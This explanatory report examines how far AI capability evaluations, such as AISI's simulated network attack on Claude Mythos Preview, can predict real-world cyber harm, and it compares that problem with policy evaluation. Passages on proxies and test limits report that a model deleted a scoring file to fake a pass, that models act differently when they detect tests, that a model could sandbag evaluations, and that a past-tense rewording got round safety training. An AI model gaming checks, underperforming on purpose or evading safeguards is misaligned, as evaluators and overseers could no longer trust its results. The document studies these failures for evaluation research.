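# Can AI capability evaluations predict real-world effects?

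## What does it mean to predict real-world effects from an AI capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when testers try to get it to perform a task. Companies test their models before release, government institutes test the companies' models, and both use the results to predict what will happen once people outside the laboratory have the system. These predictions involve things the tests mostly leave out, such as users with their own aims and defenders who try to stop attacks. People working in AI governance disagree about how far test results can support such predictions. Military planners and public policy evaluators argued over similar questions long before.

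A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network named "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from early reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

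The next step is to predict whether more organisations will be hacked. On 15 April, two British ministers told business leaders in an open letter that "the threat your business faces in cyber space is changing" (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The letter cites AISI's testing, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. AISI itself drew a narrower conclusion, that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would get into a well-defended system. The simulations AISI used still lacked those features in July 2026.

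### The terms

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe capability evaluations as tests of what AI systems can and cannot do. They distinguish these from impact evaluations, which treat a system's help as an intervention and measure its effects after deployment, usually with human subjects. The hacking test was a capability evaluation in this sense, because AISI directed the model to attack and gave it the network access it needed. The result shows what the model can do under those conditions, but not what it tends to do without such direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, adds that a demonstrated ability is weak evidence of how reliably the system will succeed in use.

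A downstream effect is a harmful or beneficial change in the world that results from the use of an AI system. An effect chain is the assumed sequence of causal steps from an AI capability to that change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches one for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this example, criminal groups with moderate resources use AI to collect the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, write the malware and compose convincing messages. These tasks then take less skill and time, so the groups attack and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. Each step depends on an assumption. The groups must be able to get hold of the model, employees must open the messages, and the firms must lack good backups.

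"The Last Ones" is a closed environment, meaning that the testers know its parts and rules and that it stays fixed while the system acts. A real company's network is an open environment, where outside influences can enter and people and organisations change their behaviour in response to what happens. Adaptation is any such change by users, attackers, defenders or institutions, whether they respond to an AI system or to a rule about it. In their letter, the ministers asked firms to adapt. If firms do, the number of break-ins will differ from what it would have been, partly because of the test that people wanted to use to forecast it.

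Several kinds of decisions depend on such predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on capability evaluations (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A government that restricts exports of AI chips or models acts on a belief about what foreign buyers could do with them and what would follow. An armed force that fields an AI-enabled system relies on its performance in trials carrying over to a battlefield where an enemy is trying to defeat the system.

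### Three inferences that people run together

Concluding from the test that "this model will lead to more hacked organisations" requires at least three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

One inference is from the system's behaviour in the test to its behaviour in use. A tester who makes it assumes that the model would do on a live network roughly what it did on the simulated one. This assumption can overstate or understate what the model would do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mix the ability in question with artefacts of the test environment, so an AI agent can pass without having the ability, or fail for an incidental reason despite having it. The AISI test could have erred in both directions. It had no defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack on a guarded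 company. But AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process in each run. Performance was still climbing at the cap, and AISI expected it to climb further beyond it, so an attacker with a larger budget might get more out of the model than the testers did.

Some researchers think better tests could make this inference more reliable. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) acknowledges that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict performance afterwards. It proposes measuring the underlying capabilities that tasks demand, rather than whether a system can do one particular task. Comparing the system's capability profile with the demands of a new task would then predict how well the system does on it, even if nobody had tested that task. In principle, the method also applies to people and to people working with AI. However,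 the paper covers workplace tasks, and in most of those nobody is trying to make the system fail.

Inferring what users will achieve from what a system does is a different kind of prediction. The simulated attack involved almost no user. It began with the attacker already having access to the network, whereas a real criminal would have to gain that access, choose a victim worth attacking and make money from controlling the network. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that a model's accuracy when working alone does not reliably predict how well people and the model will perform together.

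Evidence from defenders points the same way. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports a month-long pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used advanced models to search their own published code for weaknesses. They found 407, including some critical ones, for £13,000 in model fees. The organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when used within a well-designed process. Two models with different test scores may therefore help their users achieve nearly the same results. The pilot doesn't show how much the AI added, because the report doesn't say how many weaknesses the same teams would have found with their ordinary tools. The difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they would achieve without it is called uplift.

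The last inference is from what users achieve to what happens once others have responded. The teams in the UK government pilot had fixed every critical weakness by the time of the report, and they saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Other controls had already made some of them harmless. The organisers wrote that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Similarly, a weakness that an attacker finds leads to a break-in only if the owner hasn't fixed it first. If the model behaved on live networks exactly as it did in the test, and criminals using it found twice as many weaknesses, break-ins could still fall, because defenders with the same model might find the weaknesses sooner. Break-ins could also rise steeply if most small firms never patched their systems.

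*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a method for studying AI systems in the settings where people use them, makes similar distinctions about validity. It separates three questions: whether a test resembles the conditions of real use, whether the results hold in another setting (external validity), and what effects follow when people use the tool. It calls model-centred tests underdeveloped on the third question because they do not capture how a system's outputs change outcomes over time.

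### The "evaluation gap" in 2026

Bengio and colleagues write that performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk. They call this the "evaluation gap" and count it among the main technical obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the Mythos Preview tests.

They trace the gap to several limitations. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they claim to. For example, a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Even a sound score may not reflect what happens with real users. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores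 stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every way a system will fail. In another experiment, rewording a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

Bengio and colleagues find that controlled tests often overstate how useful an AI system will be in practice, but they worry that tests could understate its dangers. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to behave differently in the two, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A regulator therefore cannot correct for both errors by lowering every score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that shortcomings in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

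Ziosi and colleagues note that safety standards in other industries express risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not the severity or likelihood of harm, so its results "alone cannot express risk". Someone has to combine them with a wider account of who would misuse the model, by what steps and against whom, and there is little guidance on how to do so. On this view, even a flawless benchmark would leave most of the effect chain unexamined.

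They also list practical reasons why the later links get so little attention. Real tasks have vague goals and outcomes that are hard to measure. Most evaluations test a single model in isolation, and few beyond basic red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults) involve a representative number of human participants. More realistic tests are slow and costly, and in fields that touch national security, running them can itself be risky. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on how to draw inferences about real-world impact from capability assessments, or how to caveat them properly.

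### How strong is the claim?

Predicting a real-world effect from a capability can mean making one of three claims, which differ in strength. The strongest is that the capability will cause the effect. For example, if a model can complete the simulated attack, more organisations will be hacked. A weaker claim is that the effect has a fixed probability given the capability, P(effect | capability) = p, which someone can estimate now and use later. The weakest is that this probability changes as people adapt, so it depends on what attackers and defenders are doing at the time.

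Invented figures show how much the last two can differ. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of firms and 20 succeed, a rate of 2 per cent. A new model raises the rate to 3 per cent. If nothing else changes, a forecaster should expect 30 successes, but the same capability could lead to more or fewer. If the model also makes attacks cheaper, criminals may make 2,000 attempts, and a 3 per cent rate would give 60 successes. If the firms respond by patching faster and the rate drops to 1 per cent, even 1,500 attempts would yield only 15, fewer than before the model existed.

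Few evaluators claim that a capability makes an effect certain. AISI, for example, said in May 2026 that its evidence did not show how the capabilities it had measured would perform against defended company systems, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Official forecasters go further and predict effects, though they usually grade how likely those effects are. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. In a May 2025 assessment, the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more states and other groups the means to break into systems. It kept "almost certainly"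 for broader statements, such as that the growing use of AI across the country's technology gives adversaries more to attack. None of these judgements includes an estimate of how many organisations will be hacked.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use fixed probabilities. Some risk modellers break a scenario into steps, estimate a probability for each, partly from benchmark scores, and combine them into an overall figure. One argument for this is that decision-makers have to weigh the risk somehow, and the assumptions behind an explicit estimate are easier to criticise than those behind a hunch. Where behaviour changes slowly, a probability estimated this year may still be good enough next year, and the modeller can rerun the calculation when conditions change. Critics reply that the figure can go out of date as soon as people act on it, and that for rare, severe harms there may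 be no record from which to estimate it. Ziosi and colleagues see a need for better risk models, but warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

A probability that shifts can still be predictable. If forecasters know that firms patch within a month of a public warning, they can include that in the model, and the estimate will be stable again as long as firms keep patching that quickly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can predict which responses will matter and how large they will be.

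## How do evaluators get from a test score to an estimate of harm?

Companies usually go from a test score to a decision without estimating how likely any harm is. They choose in advance which result would worry them and what they will do if a model reaches it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements "if-then scenarios" and describe them as typical of the industry. They try to replace them with estimates of yearly damage in dollars. Both approaches require an account of how the harm would come about and a test of some part of that account.

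### From a threat model to a decision

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) works through the procedure with an invented case. A decision-maker has to choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it would enable software developers with no security background to attack critical infrastructure. The first step, before anyone designs a test, is to establish who will use the result and for what. In this case, experts will study the results and then decide. Only attacks inside the country in the next year matter, so evaluators can ignore attacks on nuclear plants if the country has none.

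The next step is a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, by which steps and with what resources. The decision-maker narrows it to insiders, meaning developers who already work for the infrastructure operators. This choice largely determines which capabilities are worth testing. Insiders can already program and know the systems, so a model that helps with either adds little, and they don't need to scout the target from outside. But they lack the skill to get from one computer to the more important ones on the same network while still running harmful code. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and it is the critical capability here, the one that would most increase an attacker's ability to do damage.

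Testers cannot let a model attack a real power company, so they use a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the real one. AISI's simulated company network was one such proxy. Good proxies are hard to design. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in software, so they give it code with a flaw that it must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may remember the solution. If it did not, a model with internet access may look the flaw up, and the test then measures how well it uses known flaws rather than whether it can find new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

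Gekker and colleagues collect cases where models can do well on a proxy without having the critical capability. One model had seen a challenge in its training data, so it typed out a command and the expected output, including the hidden text, without running anything. In a debugging task, the scoring compared a model's output with the contents of a file, so the model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score. A hacking competition that several groups have used to test models includes puzzles with little connection to security, such as finding a way through a maze.

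Testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. They may give it tools, better instructions, more attempts or further training. The score also depends on what they count as success. A model that completes nine-tenths of an attack but fails at the last step scores zero under pass-or-fail marking. That may be fair if the worry is a model attacking on its own, but partial success matters if a human attacker is using the model, because the human may be able to do the rest.

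Finally, the evaluators need a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the insider case, Gekker and colleagues set it at a 10 per cent success rate at writing code that moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. Testers could measure this against the security products that the country requires its infrastructure operators to use. Experts should agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute after the results are in does more harm. The 10 per cent figure is a working assumption, which Gekker and colleagues do not derive from an amount of damage that the decision-maker would accept.

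Google DeepMind's approach has the same structure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that the company first identifies plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model and estimates the damage. It then defines capability thresholds "at which misuse could occur" and maps each one to a score on a set of tests. If a model scores below the threshold, the company can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and needs no safeguards against it. If the model has the capability, the company adds safeguards and has red teams attack them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be able to do harm even if the company's own testers couldn't, since a determined attacker may put in much more effort.

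A score above the threshold means that, in the company's judgement, misuse *could* occur, but it doesn't show how often it would occur or how bad it would be. The tests of safeguards have a similar limit. Shah and colleagues write that current methods can measure how difficult it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk will take more research.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on capability thresholds. Gekker and colleagues recommend relying mainly on these rather than on risk thresholds, because experts should be able to agree quickly on whether a result has crossed a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. Testing capabilities one at a time also misses the danger that arises when several combine. Capability thresholds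 are easier to apply once results arrive, but setting one at 10 per cent rather than 1 or 40 still involves an estimate of harm, even if nobody writes it down.

### Between the threshold and the harm

An estimate of harm has to cover the whole effect chain, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. The paper's example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for particular people. A developer creates a model that can write such messages, and the model becomes available. A criminal uses it to write them automatically. The initial harm occurs when a message works and the criminal gains access to a company's sensitive information. The impact depends on what happens next. If the company makes weapons, the criminal might sell its secrets to a foreign state,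 which could copy a weapon or learn to exploit its weaknesses, and people could die as a result.

A capability test mostly concerns development. In the insider case, the 10 per cent figure applies after someone has decided to attack and asked the model for code. It doesn't account for how many developers at power companies would want to wreck their employer's network, whether a colleague would notice, or how long the electricity would stay off. The decision that follows the test mostly concerns diffusion, although governments and firms can also act at the later stages to change a capability's consequences without changing the capability itself.

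Even the claim about capability depends on assumptions. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a developer can infer from a low score that a model is safe only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, the proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous tasks, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The right proxy task depends on whether the evaluator wants to argue that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. For failure at the proxy to be evidence of safety, success at it has to be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. A model that can't write a simple working program probably can't write advanced malware either, so failure on an easy test can be very reassuring. But failure doesn't support a claim of safety if the model could do the dangerous task without the tested skill. For success at the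 proxy to be evidence of danger, it has to be close to *sufficient* for success at the dangerous task, which calls for a hard and realistic test. An evaluator who uses one task for both purposes is likely to get weak evidence for at least one of them.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find ways to cause harm that no human had considered.

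Developers also test current models to judge whether it is safe to build the next one. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind this practice. Three extend the assumptions above to models that do not exist yet. The other four are that the dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursor, that the gap between them is large enough for someone to notice in time, that evaluators keep track of everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. The assumption about the gap looks especially fragile, because one underlying improvement could produce both capabilities at once, or a model could gain both between two scheduled tests.

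They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. They also say that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well, so a strict version of the rule would halt work on high-risk systems until somebody could.

### Why a failed test does not show an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), treats a success as a lower bound on ability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. The bound holds only if the model did what the testers think it did. The model that deleted the file, for example, had not debugged anything. The bound also applies most directly to the tested conditions. If a model correctly answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard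 set, testers can expect it to answer about 60 per cent of further questions from that set, but the tasks in a real attack do not come from a standard set.

A model's failure on a test doesn't set an upper bound on what it can do, because someone else may get more out of it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model. It first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows (a type of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. Another team then ran the same model with different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work), and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several. AISI capped how much text Mythos Preview could process, so its results may also understate what that model can do. Testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do.

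A failed test is still evidence, but its weight depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it was there. Suppose they start by thinking there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If their methods would reveal it 80 per cent of the time, a failed test lowers that chance to about 17 per cent:

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

If testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a capability, and the model then fails their test, their new estimate should depend on how often their methods would reveal the capability if it were there. The chance falls to about 17 per cent if the methods would reveal it 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 41 per cent if they would reveal it 30 per cent of the time. Testers rarely know which of these rates is closer to their own.

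For misuse, though, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers will, not find its absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible in principle, since a developer can give testers a version without safety training or let them train the model further for the dangerous task. Testers lose this advantage if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leak or if the developer publishes them. The advantage may also be too small against a well-funded state. For risks from an AI system acting on its own, testers would have to match what the system can do, and it might deliberately do badly on the test.

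### Putting a number on the chain

A risk modeller who wants to estimate harm has to attach a number to each step in the chain, not only to the step that the test measured. For an attack with a known series of steps, the calculation is:

expected severe events = attempts × P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(last step | all earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability applies only to the attempts that have got that far. Attackers who have already worked their way through a network are probably better than average at avoiding detection, so using the detection rate for all intruders would understate their chances of going undetected.

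Suppose criminals make 200 intrusion attempts a year against a group of firms (all figures here are invented). Half of the attempts gain access, and 10 per cent of those lead to a completed intrusion. Of the completed intrusions, 40 per cent escape detection, and a quarter of the undetected ones cause a severe loss. An AI system then raises the completion rate to 30 per cent, and nothing else changes.

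| Step | Chance without AI | Number remaining | Chance with AI | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | – | 200 | – | 200 |
| Gain access | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Complete the intrusion | 0.10 | 10 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Escape detection | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Cause a severe loss | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The average number of severe events expected each year rises from 1.0 without AI to 3.0 with it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year with no severe event falls from 37 per cent to about 5 per cent. Because the factors multiply, tripling any one of them, such as the number of attempts or the chance of escaping detection, triples the result. Even if a modeller knows the completion rate exactly, an estimate of attempts that is wrong by a factor of three will make the estimate of harm wrong by the same factor.

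A completion rate taken directly from a capability test can be very uncertain when the test has few attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its first 10 attempts at AISI's simulated attack, a rate of 0.30. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.07 to 0.65. With the other figures in the table unchanged, that gives 0.7 to 6.5 severe events a year. This range does not include the uncertainty about whether the simulation resembles a real network.

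### The cyber risk models of December 2025

In December 2025 a group led by SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, published calculations of this kind for nine types of cyber attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and Murray and colleagues apply it in the paper on cybersecurity. They define each scenario by an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. In the scenario they describe in most detail, groups of about ten experienced criminals carry out ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The criminals break in through a flaw in a public web application and copy the data before locking it.

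The modellers first estimate a baseline, the damage attackers would do if AI gave them no significant help. They take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, and keep the ones whose failure would stop the attack. They then estimate each step's probability of success from incident reports, industry surveys and expert review. For the ransomware scenario, they put lateral movement at 65 per cent, with a plausible range of 50 to 80. They put collecting the data and controlling the malware from outside at 90 per cent each, and locking the files at 80. Multiplying these four probabilities gives 42 per cent, and including the remaining steps lowers the chance that an attack succeeds to 6.4 per cent.

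They assume 10 groups, each making 200 attacks a year, and about $0.8 million in damage for every success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The modellers checked their baseline against the historical record. If every ransomware criminal earned about as much as those in the model, victims worldwide would pay roughly $600 million a year in ransoms. The firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The baseline therefore seems to be the right order of magnitude, although the data behind it are poor. Estimates of the average ransom payment across firms of all sizes range from about $0.55 million to $3.9 million, depending on the source and the year.

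To account for AI, the modellers use benchmark scores as indicators. Cybench consists of 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. The modellers link each uncertain quantity in the scenario to one benchmark, but some of the matches are loose. Neither benchmark fits lateral movement well, so they use Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers. They also use Cybench for ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography tasks indicate how well the attackers could encrypt the victim's files.

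No data connect benchmark scores to the success rate of real attacks, so experts estimate the relationship using their judgement. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, the modellers ask what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI model that could do that task and all the easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario alone requires about 50 estimates from each person. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and they covered only that scenario.

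For the other eight, the team estimated AI's uplift to cybercrime by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself an AI model, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Bayesian network then connects the estimates. This is a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show which quantities depend on which. The benchmark score is at the top, and changing it changes the distributions below. If every step of an attack must succeed, the network multiplies the steps' probabilities. If either of two independent methods would work and the attacker can try both, the probability that at least one succeeds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, if one method has a 30 per cent chance of success and the other 20 per cent, the attacker has a 44 per cent chance.

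The last stage is sampling, because the inputs are ranges. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times (100,000 for the estimates below) produces a distribution of yearly damage.

### What the models found

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. One is the best available in October 2025, when leading models could solve just over half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. That was half a year before AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview. The other is a hypothetical AI that can solve everything in both benchmarks. These are some of the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, with the most likely value first and a 5th-to-95th-percentile range in brackets where there is one:

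| Quantity | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of lateral movement | 0.65 (0.50–0.80) | 0.70 (0.45–0.86) | 0.71 (0.46–0.89) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

The most likely values change by much less than the width of their ranges. For the AI of October 2025, the upper estimate of the number of groups is about 15 times the lower one, and all the other factors are multiplied by that number.

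The nine human experts expected considerably more damage than the simulated ones. The two groups' probabilities were close, differing by 6 per cent on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage differed in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In the human forecasts, a few extreme possibilities raised the average damage above the damage in three-quarters of the samples. Murray and colleagues think the totals from the simulated experts may be systematically too low.

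In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased expected damage, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. An AI that solved both benchmarks increased it further. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario and could be more attackers, a higher chance that an attack succeeded, or larger losses for the victim.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But part of the fall seems to come from how the method calculates averages. For quantities without a natural upper limit, it uses (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest possible values. If m is 10 and the range runs from 2 to 60, the average is 17. If an estimator keeps m at 10 but narrows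 the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so a forecast could fall even where they saw no real change. This is a good reason to treat the models' directions and rankings, as well as the dollar amounts, with some caution. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

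The models only partly account for how attackers respond to AI. Experts can raise the number of groups and attacks as benchmark scores rise. However, the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues notes that the calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. The models don't account for defenders' responses at all. The team left out new defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption looks less safe after the British pilot in which government teams used advanced models to find and fix their own weaknesses. The team also assumed that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, as if safeguards never worked. Both choices raise the estimates, while the weak treatment of rare disasters probably lowers them.

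Murray and colleagues see a clear advantage in publishing numbers because events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and the statistics show no change, the modellers have reason to review their estimates. But a figure for total damage would not show why the prediction failed. The experts might have overrated the AI, or firms might have improved their defences. Finding out would require separate counts of attempts, break-ins and completed attacks. Such records are scarce because attackers reveal little about their failures, and victims miss some attacks and often don't report the ones they notice.

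## Why can a causal link that held in a test fail outside it?

The invented forecast of 3.0 severe events a year assumes that an AI system triples the rate at which criminals complete an intrusion, and that nothing else in the chain changes. Both assumptions can be wrong, because the AI may help less outside the test, and criminals and firms may behave differently once they know what it can do. Economists and evaluators of public programmes met the same problem when policies that had worked in a trial, or seemed to work in past data, worked less well than expected after governments adopted them.

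### Missing supporting conditions

A struck match lights only if it is dry and has oxygen around it. Most causes depend on other conditions in this way. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call these conditions support factors. A good trial shows that a policy worked where researchers tried it, but someone who wants to use the policy elsewhere also needs to know which support factors it depended on and whether the new place has them.

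A bigger trial doesn't solve this, as some invented figures show. Suppose an extra teacher raises test scores by 0.3 units in schools that have a certain support factor and makes no difference in the others. Then:

average effect = share of schools with the support factor × effect in those schools

If 60 per cent of the schools in the trial have the factor, the average effect in the trial is 0.18. In a region where only 10 per cent have it, the same policy raises scores by 0.03. Testing more schools like those in the trial would make the 0.18 estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for the other region.

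A trial in Kenya came close to testing this directly. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired contract teachers, who work on fixed terms for less pay than civil servants. Schools can refuse to renew the contracts of teachers who perform badly, which gives these teachers a reason to make an effort. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the policy would still work if the government ran it.

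Researchers randomly divided 192 government primary schools across all eight Kenyan provinces into three groups of 64. In one group, each school received money for a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local arm of an international charity. In another, the Ministry of Education ran the same programme with the same contract terms and timetable. The third group got no contract teachers. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and pupils took tests in English and maths before and after.

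The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

| How the researchers compared schools | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Final scores, adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
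| Change within each school over time | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Bold and colleagues prefer the two adjusted comparisons and conclude that the policy worked under the charity and had no effect under the government. The gap depends on adjusting for starting scores. Schools in the government group happened to start with higher scores than those in the charity group, so their final scores make their progress look greater than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers drew the groups by lot and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the draw. But the starting difference was within the range of chance, and the adjusted gap is only moderately certain. The trial is therefore good evidence that the organisation running a programme can matter, but weaker evidence that the government's version had no effect.

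Administration was worse under the government than under the charity. Teachers in the government group waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two in the charity group, and pupils made less progress where the delays were longer. Teacher quality doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between the groups. The ministry's recruits had slightly more education than the charity's, and none of the teachers' measured characteristics was clearly related to pupils' progress.

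Bold and colleagues put more weight on the teachers' union. In October 2010, before the trial had finished, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The union sued and organised protests that ended in a national strike. In September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent civil servants. The deal didn't formally cover the teachers in the trial, but those in the ministry's programme had more reason than the charity's teachers to expect the same treatment. When researchers interviewed them afterwards, 38 per cent said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of the charity's teachers. Teachers who expect a permanent job have little reason to worry that the school might not renew their contract. If this explanation is right, the missing support factor was the teachers' belief that the terms of their contracts would hold.

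The evidence for the union's role is much weaker than the evidence for the gap. In the government group, progress was about 0.3 standard deviations lower where the teacher had been in contact with the union, and about 0.26 lower where the school had also received one of the 18,000 new teachers. The charity's schools showed no such pattern. From this, Bold and colleagues estimate that the political backlash accounts for about half of the gap. But union contact was not random, so the schools that had it may have differed in other ways. The estimates also rest on only about 100 observations and barely pass a lenient test of statistical significance.

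The government's failure wasn't inevitable either. The researchers also varied the pay, the hiring method, and whether each school's management committee of parents and staff was trained to supervise the teacher. Government schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and training improved by 0.53 standard deviations, though only four schools had that combination, so the figure is very uncertain. When the government expanded the programme nationally, it left out the training.

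The rise in the criminals' completion rate from 0.10 to 0.30 may need support factors too. Attackers may have to know how to set up the software around the model, and the networks they attack may have to resemble the simulated one. Suppose these conditions hold in one attempt in ten, and the AI makes no difference in the rest. The completion rate then rises only to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12, and the forecast becomes:

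200 × 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.2

The original forecast was that the AI would add 2.0 severe events a year to the baseline of 1.0, but it now adds 0.2. The test could still have measured the model's ability correctly.

### People respond to the rule

The Kenyan union changed a policy's effect by fighting it, but people can also do so just by making sensible decisions under the new rules. The American economist Robert Lucas based a general criticism of economic forecasting on this point in 1976.

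Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to compare policies that no government had tried. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes their method roughly as:

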